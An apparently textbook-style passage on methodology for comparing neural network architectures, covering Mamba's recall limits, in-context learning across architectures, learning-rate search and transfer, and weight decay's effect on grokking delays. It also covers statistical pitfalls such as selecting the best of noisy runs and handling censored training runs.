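Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out where that limit lies. In a simplified one-layer Mamba, a short convolution joins each token to the one before it, so a value arrives together with its key. The layer multiplies the value *v* by a compressed version of the key, *k̃*, and adds the product to the state. When a query *q* arrives, multiplying the state by its compressed version *q̃* gives

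v₁(k̃₁·q̃) + v₂(k̃₂·q̃) + …

If the compression keeps different keys nearly perpendicular, k̃·q̃ is close to 1 for the matching key and close to 0 for the rest, so the right value dominates the sum. Each of the other pairs adds a small error, and these errors accumulate as pairs are added. Koren and colleagues proved that reliable recall requires the width D times the state size N to grow in proportion to F log V, and that this growth is enough, where F is the number of pairs and V is the vocabulary size. When they translated the states of trained networks back into tokens, they found the pairs stored in this way.

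Mamba's memory is limited by the number of pairs rather than the length of the sequence. Going from 256 tokens with 16 pairs to 512 tokens with 64 pairs doubles the required width under *Zoology*'s rule and roughly quadruples the required D × N under the newer law. Width also understates Mamba's memory, because the standard version stores 16 state values per channel. The proofs cover a simplified model, and the full Mamba follows the law only with a fitted constant.

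There is also evidence of a limit that tuning cannot remove. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* studies a regression task in which a network must find the relevant earlier input by its content. It proves that state-space models with Mamba-style gates must be exponentially wider than softmax attention to keep the accumulated error equally low. The proof concerns what the networks can represent, so it holds at any learning rate. Okpekpe and Orvieto's conclusion is therefore too broad for the two families as a whole, though it is well supported for Mamba on their task.

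Success on a task doesn't show how a network solved it, so Okpekpe and Orvieto looked for clues in the loss curves. One-layer attention showed a sudden bump in its loss, like the one that accompanies the formation of induction heads in deeper transformers, but its accuracy stayed flat. They suggest that the network was starting to form induction heads that a single layer cannot use. Mamba showed a similar bump and did solve the task, but they describe its training as unlike the formation of induction heads. Loss curves are too ambiguous to settle whether either bump reflects induction heads forming.

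Interventions give better evidence. In 2025, Arora, Rathi and colleagues used them to trace Mamba's pairing of keys with values to its short convolution, which plays the same role in Koren and colleagues' account. But when Okpekpe and Orvieto trained Mamba without the convolution, it still reached 98%. Mamba seems to use the convolution when it has one, but it can learn the task without it. A claim about "Mamba's mechanism" has to specify which components the model had.

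It is still unclear why Mamba trains well only in a narrow range of learning rates. Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect the decay factors in A, which multiply together over the distance between a pair and its query. A factor of 0.95 per token leaves only 0.00004 of the signal after 200 tokens, and the gradient shrinks with it. DeltaNet, a recurrent model whose updates need not shrink the signal in this way, trained over about as wide a range as transformers. It also has a larger state, which may have helped, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of decay. Whether a narrow range counts against an architecture depends on what the claim compares.

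### In-context learning without attention

Careful tuning does not always explain a disagreement. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either memorize the labels or use the label of a matching image earlier in the sequence. In 90% of sequences, the ninth image's character had already appeared three times, which made the earlier labels useful. The test used two new characters with randomly assigned labels, so memorizing was useless and guessing scored 50%.

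Chan and colleagues searched for good settings for each architecture. Transformers learned to use earlier parts of their input, but plain recurrent networks and LSTMs never beat chance. The researchers concluded that architecture matters along with data.

Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is Attention Required for ICL?*, tested thirteen architectures and found in-context learning in all of them. This result comes from three other tasks, including associative recall, where memorizing is not an option. On Chan and colleagues' image task, twelve of the thirteen learned in context in at least one run, including plain recurrent networks and LSTMs, which contradicts the earlier result. The exception was LightConv, a convolutional network that weights earlier positions the same way regardless of their content.

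The two studies differed in more than their learning rates.

| | Chan and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rates | 15 random values from 0.00001 to 0.1 | 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001 |
| Warmup | random, 1 to 10,000 steps | linear |
| Seeds per setting | 1 | 3 |
| Layers | 2 or 12 | 4, 8 or 12 |
| Width of recurrent networks | same as the transformer | same, plus wider versions with about 500,000 parameters |
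| Optimizer and decay of the rate | Adam, inverse square root | AdamW, cosine |
| Training steps | 500,000 | 100,000 |

Chan and colleagues searched the wider range, which contains all three of the later study's learning rates. On average, about four of their fifteen draws for each architecture and depth would fall between 0.0001 and 0.001, so they were not simply searching the wrong range.

Chan and colleagues may have done too few runs. If an architecture trained only at learning rates within a single factor-of-two window, fifteen random draws over four orders of magnitude would all miss that window with probability (1 − 0.3/4)¹⁵, or 31%. If only one run in four succeeded even inside the window, the chance of no success would rise to 75%. More seeds would help with the second problem, since Chan and colleagues used only one per setting. But the different depths, widths, optimizers and schedules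 could also explain the change, and comparing the two papers can't separate these explanations.

Lee and colleagues found that recurrent networks failed the image task on average, and they credit the rare exceptions to "luck with our hyperparameter sweep". With the same 90% mix of sequences, the best plain recurrent network reached 68% and the best LSTM 67% after 30,000 steps, when the best transformers scored 94%. Both recurrent networks were back near chance by 100,000 steps. Their peaks were small and temporary, but they were not measurement noise. In a control condition that gave no reason to look back, the best runs stayed within about five points of chance. The results refute the claim that recurrent networks cannot learn in context on this task, but transformers do so far more reliably.

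Reporting only the best run would hide this. On the hardest version of associative recall that Lee and colleagues used, the best LSTM scored 74% and the best transformer of the Llama 2 design scored 80%, a gap of 6 points. Averaged over all runs, the LSTM scored 16% and the transformer still scored 80%, a gap of 64 points.

Mamba also scored 80% on both measures, so it trained reliably at all three learning rates. This is surprising given Okpekpe and Orvieto's results. Lee and colleagues used a vocabulary of 40 tokens instead of 8,192, and networks with at least four layers, so Mamba's narrow window of workable learning rates apparently depends on the task and the rest of the set-up.

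### When the choice of search space decides the result

The range of settings an experimenter searches can change the conclusion even when every search is done in good faith. Cooper, Lu and colleagues show this for optimizers in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, and the argument carries over to architectures. They trained a convolutional network to classify small images. When they tuned the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, SGD reached higher accuracy than Adam. When they also tuned ε, the constant in the denominator of Adam's step, the two did equally well. A significance test doesn't protect against this dependence on the search space, because it measures variation between runs within a single space.

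The values of ε that worked were between 10¹⁰ and 10¹², so large that the √*v* in Adam's denominator is negligible. Each weight's step is then proportional to *m*, the running average of its gradient, which makes Adam essentially SGD with momentum. The larger search space therefore contained a close copy of the optimizer Adam was being compared with, so Adam could hardly do worse. One can reasonably object that Adam with such a large ε is no longer Adam in any useful sense. Architecture comparisons raise the same problem when the search includes width or depth. In the copying task, whether Mamba matched the transformer depended on whether the experimenter could widen Mamba.

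Cooper and colleagues turn the worry into a formal condition. Let *p* be a conclusion such as "J performs better than K". Write B*p* for "the researcher concludes *p*" and ◇ₜ for "a search costing at most *t* could bring it about". A procedure is safe from deception if

¬(◇ₜ B*p* ∧ ◇ₜ B¬*p*)

The condition means that if one choice of search ranges and seeds within the budget could lead the researcher to conclude *p*, no other choice could lead to the opposite conclusion. One way to meet it is to run K × R random trials, split them into R groups of K, and accept a conclusion only if all R groups support it. If the permitted search ranges do not differ too much, R needs to grow only with the square root of the budget *t*.

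They tried a looser version on their own example, running each optimizer 200 times and repeatedly comparing small subsamples of the runs. About 21% of the repetitions favoured SGD over Adam, and 79% did not. Requiring 75% agreement would therefore lead to the conclusion that SGD is not better, while requiring 80% would lead to no conclusion. The method guards against inconsistent conclusions but does not guarantee true ones. It also shows how much evidence a claim of "no difference" needs, which matters when reporting that tuning closed a gap.

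### Reusing a learning rate across sizes

Searching at every width is expensive, so experimenters like to tune a small network and reuse its learning rate in a larger one. Under standard training this fails, because the best rate moves as the network grows. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, found these best rates for small language models:

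| Width | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Mamba | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

A learning rate of 0.003 is the transformer's best rate at width 256 but ten times its best rate at width 1,024. For Mamba, the same rate is poor at width 256 and the best one tested at width 1,024. If an experimenter used 0.003 throughout, Mamba could appear to improve relative to the transformer as the networks got wider, purely because of the learning rate.

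Maximal update parameterization, or μP, is a set of rules designed to keep the best learning rate the same as a network gets wider. It scales the initial weights with width and divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by the width, so that each step changes the weights by about the same proportion in small and large networks. Using μP, Seo and colleagues found the same best base rate, 1.0, at all three widths for transformers, Mamba and five hybrids of the two. The best rate also did not change as they varied the depth from 4 to 32 layers. Earlier theory had suggested that state-space layers need their own scaling rules, but when Seo and colleagues applied those rules, the best rate drifted in all six architectures that contained Mamba layers. The standard diagnostic for μP did not predict which version would work, since every version failed it. Anyone relying on the best rate to transfer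 between widths should therefore test this directly at two or more widths.

Learning-rate transfer has limits that matter for comparing architectures. Seo and colleagues used a single seed and tested learning rates spaced by a factor of about three. They chose the best rate by training loss, but on their smallest dataset, a rate ten times lower gave the lowest loss on unseen text. Loss on ordinary text also tends to change gradually with the learning rate, whereas recall in Mamba appears and disappears abruptly, so a rate that transfers well for loss could fall outside the range in which Mamba learns recall. Because μP changes the initial weights as well as the learning rate, a network trained with it might learn a different mechanism.

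### Running the search

A good search starts with widely spaced learning rates over a wide range, the same for both architectures, and then adds values between the most promising ones. The spacing is fine enough when several neighbouring rates succeed. If one rate succeeds but its neighbours fail, the range of working rates is probably narrower than the spacing, and the successful rate was included by luck. An architecture that has failed at every rate needs the finer grid most, because its working rates may lie between the values tried.

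When the best value lies at the end of the grid, the experimenter should extend the grid until performance gets worse on both sides of the best value, as Cooper and colleagues recommend. In the table above, Mamba's best rate under standard training at the two larger widths was 0.003, the lowest value in Seo and colleagues' grid, so the true optimum at those widths may be lower.

Both architectures should get the same number of runs and the same rule for adding more. Otherwise the experimenter can keep searching until a favoured architecture wins. Even with equal budgets, the search is more likely to miss the learning rates that work for the architecture with the narrower window. That is acceptable if the claim is about what people get for a given amount of tuning. A claim that an architecture cannot learn something requires a search fine enough to find a narrow window, with several seeds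 at each rate, even if the other architecture needs no such search.

Picking the highest of many scores also favours lucky runs, so the experimenter should choose the rate on validation data and then train again at that rate with new seeds. In the version of AdamW that multiplies the decay by the learning rate, raising the learning rate η at a fixed decay coefficient λ also strengthens the weight decay, so a sweep over η measures the combined effect of both. A sweep over peak rates also doesn't test different schedules, though a study of recall discussed under training length does vary the schedule.

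A paper that compares architectures should plot the full curve of results against learning rate for each one, including failed runs and every seed. Readers can then work out the fixed-recipe, best-recipe and average contrasts between two architectures. If the paper makes a claim about a mechanism, it should also plot the share of each architecture's networks that have the mechanism at each learning rate.

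## Regularization strength in comparisons of transformers and MLPs

The delay before grokking depends heavily on weight decay, so a comparison of how fast two architectures grok depends on the weight decay coefficient λ used for each. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) tried to separate the effects of architecture from those of regularization and optimization on modular addition. Their experiments show that weight decay has a large effect, but they support the conclusions about architecture much less strongly.

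### Two weight-decay sweeps

The networks add modulo 97. Manir and Rupa trained them on 1,882 of the 9,409 possible pairs, about 20%, and used the same split throughout. They define the grokking delay as

ΔT = T_grok − T_train

where T_train is the first step at which training accuracy reaches 99%, and T_grok is the first step at which test accuracy does.

The main comparison is between a one-layer transformer and an MLP with four hidden layers, both 512 units wide. The transformer trains with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001. The MLP trains at 0.03 using SGD with momentum, in which each step follows a running sum of recent gradients. The comparison covers a range of weight decays for each architecture, with three seeds per value and at most 400,000 steps.

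| Network | λ | Runs that grokked | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, SGD | 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – |
| | 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| | 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| | 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 |
| | 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
| | 0.002 and 0.005 | 0 of 3 at each | did not fit the training data |
| Transformer, AdamW | 0.01 | 0 of 3 | – |
| | 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 202,667 |
| | 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 35,333 |
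| | 1 | 3 of 3 | 44,000 |
| | 2 | 3 of 3 | 65,333 |
| | 5 | 3 of 3 | 24,000 |

The MLP's delay is nearly proportional to 1/λ. The delay times λ is 22 at λ = 0.0001, 23 at 0.0005 and 25 at 0.001. By the same rule, the delay at 0.00001 would be about 2.2 million steps, so those three runs may have been too short. The MLP groks fastest at 0.001, but at 0.002 it cannot fit its training data.

### Why weight decay sets the pace

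Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, derive the 1/λ relation for a simplified class of networks trained with squared error. Weight decay keeps pulling the outputs below their targets, so some error remains after the network has classified every training example correctly. For each pattern in the targets, the fraction still missing from the output is

Dλ / (Λ + Dλ)

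Here Λ measures how strongly the network's current features can express the pattern, D is the number of weight layers, and λ is rescaled to match the loss. The error is largest for patterns that the features express poorly, and it keeps changing the features until they express those patterns better. In modular addition, the patterns are waves, like the sines and cosines in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. This slow change in the features advances by ηλ per step, so it takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ).

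Pracher and colleagues tested the prediction on 7,560 MLPs and 1,890 transformers, each trained with a different combination of learning rate η and weight decay λ. Among the networks that grokked, the time to generalize followed 1/(ηλ) in both architectures, although the transformer violates the theory's assumptions. Too much weight decay made both architectures fail. They also note that some linear models with fixed features follow the same relation. Similar timing in two architectures is therefore not evidence that they learn the same way.

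The effect also appears outside arithmetic. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to match entities in two groups that share the same internal relations. Weight decay of 0.01 or 0.1 made this ability appear sooner. Weight decay of 1 prevented it, although the networks still learned to chain two known facts.

In Manir and Rupa's transformer, the delay falls by a factor of 5.7 between λ = 0.1 and 0.5, close to the factor of 5 that the rule predicts. Above 0.5 it rises and falls with no clear trend. Reviewing earlier work in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) note that under decoupled weight decay, the kind AdamW uses, the weights are an average of recent updates over about 1/(ηλ) steps. The transformer's delay is about 20 times this averaging period at λ = 0.1 and about 120 times at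 λ = 5, so at high λ something other than weight decay must be limiting its speed.

Manir and Rupa also report that the transformer's best λ is 5,000 times the MLP's, and they attribute this to the way AdamW scales gradients. Differences in learning rate and momentum explain most of that factor more simply. Each step shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ, which is 0.005 for the transformer and 0.00003 for the MLP, a ratio of 167. They used PyTorch, whose SGD adds the decay to the gradient before applying momentum, and a momentum of 0.9 multiplies the long-run effect of a constant term by ten. This reduces the ratio to about 17. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) varies momentum as well as η and λ for an MLP trained this way.

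### From 2.18 to 1.11 to 1.90

An early estimate by Manir and Rupa put the transformer's delay at 2.18 times the MLP's. They withdrew it because they had trained the transformer with a poorly chosen weight decay and learning rate. With what they call canonical settings and five seeds per architecture, the ratio was 1.11. When they repeated the comparison at the best λ from each sweep, again with five seeds, the ratio rose to 1.90.

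| Settings | λ, MLP | λ, transformer | MLP delay, mean ± SD | Transformer delay, mean ± SD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 0.0005 | 1 | 45,600 ± 5,550 | 50,800 ± 22,565 | 1.11 |
| Best in each sweep | 0.001 | 5 | 26,800 ± 6,419 | 50,800 ± 38,745 | 1.90 |

The abstract cites 1.11 as evidence that the gap "largely disappears". The paper later calls 1.90 the definitive comparison and concludes that architecture has a real but moderate effect.

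The transformer's mean delay is 50,800 steps in both rows, so the larger ratio comes entirely from the improvement in the MLP, which λ = 1 had slowed. Manir and Rupa instead say that the first ratio was small because λ = 1 was a poor choice for the transformer. But the transformer was the slower network, so giving it a better λ should have made the gap smaller.

### How much of the gap is noise

Five seeds are few when runs vary this much. Welch's t compares the difference between two means with the uncertainty in that difference:

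t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m is a mean, s a standard deviation and n the number of runs. For the ratio of 1.11 this gives 5,200/10,392, or 0.5. For the ratio of 1.90 it gives 24,000/17,564, or 1.4. With these sample sizes and spreads, t would have to reach about 2.7 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so neither gap is distinguishable from zero.

The results for individual seeds in the first comparison are just as inconclusive. The transformer's delays were 30,000, 32,000, 42,000, 74,000 and 76,000 steps, and the MLP's ranged from 40,000 to 54,000. The median delay was 42,000 steps for the transformer and 44,000 for the MLP, so the transformer was slightly faster by this measure.

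The two architectures may still grok at different speeds. The 95% confidence interval for the second comparison runs from the transformer being 24,000 steps faster than the MLP to 72,000 steps slower. At the upper end, the transformer's delay would be almost four times the MLP's. When Manir and Rupa switched to modular multiplication, the transformer was again slower, by a factor of 1.42, with t about 1.3. This adds a little evidence that transformers grok more slowly, but they used the same two optimizers as before.

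Weight decay has a much clearer effect on the MLP. Raising λ from 0.0005 to 0.001 reduced the MLP's delay from 45,600 to 26,800 steps (t ≈ 5).

### Picking the best of several noisy results

In the sweep, the transformer's mean delay at λ = 5 was 24,000 steps over three seeds. With five seeds, it was 50,800 steps. The lowest of several noisy averages is probably low partly by luck, so it tends to rise when measured again.

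To estimate the size of this effect, suppose that λ makes no difference between 0.5 and 5, and that every setting in that range has a true mean of 50,800 steps and the standard deviation of 38,745 seen at λ = 5. An average over three seeds then has a standard error of about 22,400. If the errors are roughly normal, the lowest of four such averages is expected to fall about 23,000 steps below the true mean, at around 28,000. A result of 24,000 is therefore unsurprising even if λ = 5 is no better than the rest. The order of the averages also suggests that the differences are noise, since λ = 2 gave the longest delay of the four and λ = 5 the shortest. Because 5 was the highest value in the sweep, a higher value might work better.

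Running more seeds at the chosen λ was right, and it exposed the problem. If Manir and Rupa had compared the winners of the two sweeps directly, they would have found the transformer slightly faster, at 24,000 against 25,333. But they still treated λ = 5 as the transformer's optimum after seeing the new result. The delay at the MLP's chosen λ rose only slightly, from 25,333 to 26,800, because the MLP's runs vary little and neighbouring values of λ give very different delays.

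Selecting λ therefore affects the two architectures unequally. The architecture with noisier runs looks better than it is if nobody repeats the measurement, because chance lowers its minimum more. When the measurement is repeated, that architecture can be at a disadvantage, because noise may have led to a poor choice of λ.

*How to Tame Grokking* (Kazanskii, 2026) is a clear example of the first problem. The paper introduces a regularizer that pushes internal representations into fewer dimensions, and tests it on several tasks, including combining permutations. On that task, one setting of the regularizer for transformers appears in three separate sweeps, with mean grokking times of 68,000, 48,900 and 93,600 steps. The summary table uses 48,900 and reports a 1.48-fold improvement over the 72,600 steps of ordinary training. The average of the three results is about 70,200 steps, only about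 3% fewer than ordinary training.

### The two missing combinations

In the first comparison, the two values of λ differ by a factor of 2,000 and the optimizers also differ, although Manir and Rupa describe their settings as matched.

| | SGD with momentum | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | run | not run |
| Transformer | not run | run |

All the MLPs were trained with SGD and all the transformers with AdamW, so the effects of optimizer and architecture cannot be separated in these runs. The transformer was also trained with gradient clipping, which limits the size of the gradient at each step, while the four-layer MLP was not. Because the recipes differ, the comparison is not a fixed-recipe contrast. The ratio of 1.90 comes closer to a best-recipe contrast, but only λ was tuned, and only under one optimizer per architecture.

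Manir and Rupa acknowledge that they have not fully isolated architecture from optimization, and say that each architecture needs its own optimizer to train stably. Other work suggests that the missing combinations of architecture and optimizer are possible. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, trained both an MLP and a transformer on modular addition using AdamW with λ = 1. The transformers in Pracher and colleagues' grid used plain SGD, and many of them grokked. Their task was addition modulo 23 with squared error, and the grid included learning rates up to 1,000, so anyone filling in the table would have to tune the new combinations from scratch.

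### Does depth prevent grokking?

In a separate experiment, Manir and Rupa varied the depth of the MLP. Out of five runs at each depth, four grokked with two hidden layers, none grokked with four layers, and three grokked with eight layers. The eight-layer network had skip connections and layer normalization, which rescales the activations to a standard size. They conclude that deeper networks need such stabilization to grok.

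However, the MLP in their architecture comparison also had four hidden layers and neither of these features, and it grokked every time.

| Four-layer MLP | Depth experiment | Architecture comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 512 |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| λ | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| Runs that grokked | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

If these settings made no difference, a split this complete between the two groups would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Having four layers does not prevent grokking.

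Manir and Rupa give two incompatible explanations for the failures. In the depth experiment, they suggest that the network memorized its training data and could not escape that solution. When they discuss activation functions, they say that weight decay stopped the same configuration from memorizing at all. The results favour the second explanation, since none of the five runs has a recorded T_train. The weight-decay sweep also supports it, because λ = 0.002 stopped the wider MLP from fitting too.

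Depth may still matter in combination with weight decay. The two-layer MLP had the same width, learning rate and λ as the four-layer one that failed, and it grokked in four runs out of five. Pracher and colleagues' formula multiplies λ by the number of layers, because shrinking every weight by the same factor reduces a deeper network's output more. A network with two hidden layers has four weight matrices, counting the input embedding and the output layer, and one with four hidden layers has six. If we ignore biases and treat the activation function as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, halving every weight divides the first network's output by 16 and the second's by 64. A λ that a shallow network tolerates may therefore be too strong for a deeper one. Sweeping λ separately at each depth would test this explanation.

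The eight-layer network's success doesn't isolate the effect of the skip connections, because that network was also twice as wide as the failed one and used gradient clipping, and Manir and Rupa report no plain eight-layer MLP for comparison. Minegishi and colleagues were more cautious about a similar problem. Deeper transformers did worse on their analogy task at the default settings, but a learning-rate sweep restored strong performance. Minegishi and colleagues warn against interpreting the original result as a limit of the architecture.

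### Activation functions

A similar reversal appeared when Manir and Rupa changed the activation function of the four-layer MLP. Using the two sets of settings in the table above, they compared ReLU with GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, and with tanh, which maps every number to between −1 and 1.

| | Settings of the depth experiment | Settings of the architecture comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, mean delay 45,600 |
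| ReLU | 2 of 5, mean delay 266,000 | 5 of 5, mean delay 196,800 |
| Tanh | 3 of 5, mean delay 242,667 | 2 of 5, mean delay 188,000 |

GELU came last under one set of settings and first under the other. Manir and Rupa rightly treat this as an interaction and attribute it to weight decay. But width and learning rate changed along with λ, so the runs show only an interaction with the combined change in settings. The difference in the first column between 0 successes and 2 or 3 could also easily be chance, because each count comes from only five runs.

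GELU's advantage over ReLU in the second column is a factor of 4.3, but only for those settings. Comparing each function at its best would require sweeping λ for ReLU as well. Elsewhere, Manir and Rupa say that GELU shrinks the weights 6.9 times faster than ReLU, based on delays of 26,000 and 180,000 steps. But that comparison used λ = 0.001 for GELU and 0.0005 for ReLU. With λ = 0.0005, the GELU run took 54,000 steps, which reduces the factor to 3.3, so about half of the reported speed-up came from stronger weight decay.

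### Does attention make the solution sparser?

Manir and Rupa also suggest that attention favours sparse solutions, meaning that the learned mechanism uses few frequencies. They split the embeddings of the 97 numbers from trained networks into waves of different frequencies and calculated the share of the total energy in the five strongest, which would be about 10% if the energy were spread evenly. The share was 98.5% for the transformer, 74.7% for the MLP with GELU and 75.6% for the MLP with ReLU.

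The difference is large, but each figure comes from a single run. The transformer also trained with AdamW and λ = 5, and the MLPs with SGD and λ = 0.001, which gives the transformer about 17 times as much decay per step, as calculated above. Weight decay can itself make a solution sparser. In the small networks without attention studied in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each neuron had a main frequency mixed with weaker ones by the end of memorization, and weight decay then removed the weaker ones.

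Recurrent networks can also reach sparse solutions without it. The 2025 paper *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* finds six to eight significant frequencies in networks that solve modular addition, at every training-set size it covers, from 30% to 70% of the input pairs.

The measure gives higher scores to networks that use very few frequencies. A network that relied on exactly seven equally strong frequencies and no others would score 5/7, or 71%. The MLPs' scores of about 75% could therefore come from clean solutions with six or seven frequencies, or from five main frequencies with a lot of noise. In addition, one of the transformer's five strongest frequencies is zero, which is constant across all 97 numbers and so cannot help to tell them apart.

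A fairer test would train both architectures with AdamW at several values of λ, with several seeds at each, and measure both the number of frequencies and their share. If the transformer were still sparser at equal λ, attention would be a more plausible cause.

Manir and Rupa also infer that networks grok at a threshold average weight size that depends on width and not on architecture. Their evidence is that the five networks of width 512 that they tracked had similar average weight sizes when they grokked, around 0.022. They again ran each configuration once. In the transformer, raising λ from 1 to 5 lowered this size from 0.0254 to 0.0160, so width alone does not set the threshold. That change is much larger than the difference between the transformer (0.0254) and the MLP (0.0236) at the canonical settings.

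### A study with the opposite ranking

In July 2026 Kazanskii reported that transformers grok much faster than MLPs. He trained both on addition modulo 97 with AdamW, a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.1, so the comparison isn't confounded by different optimizers. The transformer took 66,400 steps on average and the MLP 362,100, even with one failed MLP run counted as only 500,000 steps. The gap is much larger than the variation between seeds (t ≈ 6). Kazanskii speculates that transformers may grok faster because attention, skip connections and normalization already favour structured representations.

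The gap is good evidence that the two architectures differ under a fixed training recipe with λ = 0.1, but it is little evidence about architecture in general, because λ = 0.1 suits this MLP badly. In a later comparison of ways to speed up grokking, Kazanskii trained the same MLP with λ = 1, and its mean time to grok fell to 27,200 steps, less than half the transformer's time at λ = 0.1. The times varied widely between seeds, but all five runs grokked, and the 1/λ rule predicts a similar mean of about 36,000 steps.

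There is no result for the transformer on addition at λ = 1, so its lead might or might not hold at that value. For the MLP, a tenfold change in λ changed the grokking time by a factor of 13, which is larger than the factor of 5.5 credited to architecture. The two studies used different networks, training fractions and definitions of grokking time, so their ratios are not directly comparable. Still, one would expect their opposite rankings if an MLP's speed depends mainly on λ, because Manir and Rupa gave the MLP the best λ they could find and Kazanskii gave it one far below its best.

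For combining permutations, Kazanskii reports 72,600 steps for the transformer and 300,200 for the MLP, but their training settings also differed. The transformer trained with a learning rate of 0.0003 and weight decay of λ = 1, and the MLP with 0.001 and 0.1, so the transformer's weights decayed three times as fast per step. This stronger decay may explain some of the transformer's lead.

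## Training length and learning-rate schedule

Manir and Rupa's MLPs with the weakest weight decay may have failed to grok only because training stopped too soon. Every comparison at a single stopping point has this problem, because the result depends both on how fast each architecture learns and on what it ends up learning. Suppose architecture A always learns mechanism M at about step 2,000 and architecture B at about step 6,000. An experimenter who stops at step 4,000 finds M in every A network and no B network, and may conclude that the architectures solve the task differently. One who stops at step 10,000 finds M in all of them. If another mechanism later replaces M, and does so sooner in A, an experimenter who stops even later may find M only in B.

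### Runs that stop before the event

Statisticians call a run censored if it stopped before the event of interest, since it gives only a lower bound on the event's time. Leaving out censored runs makes an architecture look too fast, and so does treating the stopping point as the time of the event. The Kaplan–Meier estimator avoids both mistakes. *Too much information* (2022), a study of programs that solve logic problems, uses it for programs stopped before they finish. It estimates the share of runs that are still without the event at step *t*:

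S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Each step up to *t* at which an event occurred contributes one factor, where *d* is the number of events at that step and *n* is the number of runs still under observation just before it. Here are five invented runs.

| Step | Runs under observation | What happens | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | one network learns M | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 2,000 | 4 | one network learns M | 0.80 × 3/4 = 0.60 |
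| 2,500 | 3 | the computer crashes and ends one run | 0.60 |
| 4,000 | 2 | one network learns M | 0.60 × 1/2 = 0.30 |
| 5,000 | 1 | training ends | 0.30 |

An estimated 70% of networks learn M by step 5,000. Counting the crashed run as a failure would give 60%, and dropping it would give 75%. The estimator includes that run up to the point where it crashed, assuming that the crash was unrelated to how close the network was to learning M.

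The hazard is the chance that a network without M learns it in the next short interval, and the hazard ratio is one architecture's hazard divided by another's. If the chance in every 100 steps is 1% for architecture A and 6% for architecture B, the hazard ratio of B to A is about 6.

| Stopping point | A networks with M | B networks with M | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 steps | 18% | 71% | 53 |
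| 10,000 steps | 63% | almost 100% | 36 |
| 40,000 steps | 98% | almost 100% | 2 |

The gap shrinks from 53 points to 2 while the hazard ratio stays the same. The hazard ratio therefore better describes a difference in speed, and the last row is better evidence about what the two architectures eventually learn.

Average training times also need care, because they depend on how researchers count runs that fail to generalize. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) trained small transformers on modular addition for up to 50,000 steps. Two of their configurations rescale the network's internal vectors to length one and differ only in a factor that multiplies its output scores. With a factor of 1, nine of ten networks generalized, after 911 steps on average. With a factor of 10, all ten did, after 1,240 steps on average. The first configuration therefore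 looks faster when the average includes only successful runs. The second looks faster on the restricted mean, which counts a run that fails to generalize as 50,000 steps and is 5,820 for the first configuration and 1,240 for the second. A single failed run causes this reversal, so researchers should report the number of failures next to either average.

### Do transformers learn hierarchical sentence structure?

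To turn "The cat that can't swim will sleep" into a question, English speakers move "will", because it belongs to the main clause. This is a hierarchical rule. A simpler, linear rule would move the first auxiliary verb, "can't", and produce an ungrammatical question. Researchers train networks on sentences that both rules turn into the same question, then test them on sentences where the rules differ. A network that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% on this test, and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%.

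Petty and Frank (2021) and Mueller et al. (2022) found that transformers failed such tests, which looked like a limit of the architecture. Both groups stopped training when accuracy levelled off on held-out sentences of the same kind as the training data. But either rule gives perfect accuracy on those sentences, so accuracy can level off while the network is still changing from one rule to the other.

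Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained for 300,000 steps, much longer than the earlier studies. They trained transformers with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers, using ten seeds at each depth, on 100,000 examples of question formation and another 100,000 of tense inflection, in which a verb must agree with its subject rather than the nearest noun. At the best depth, average test accuracy on questions rose from below 40%, at the point where the earlier studies would have stopped, to nearly 90% at the end. On tense inflection it rose from below 50% to nearly 80%. Improvement was also delayed on a third task, matching nested brackets.

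Depth also mattered. Most seeds passed 80% at intermediate depths, but few or none did in the shallowest and deepest networks. The earlier studies had used one to three layers or twelve, which may also have contributed to their failures. But the effect of depth was measured at only one stopping point, and the best learning rate was the highest of the three that Murty and colleagues tried, so the deepest networks might succeed with more steps or a different rate.

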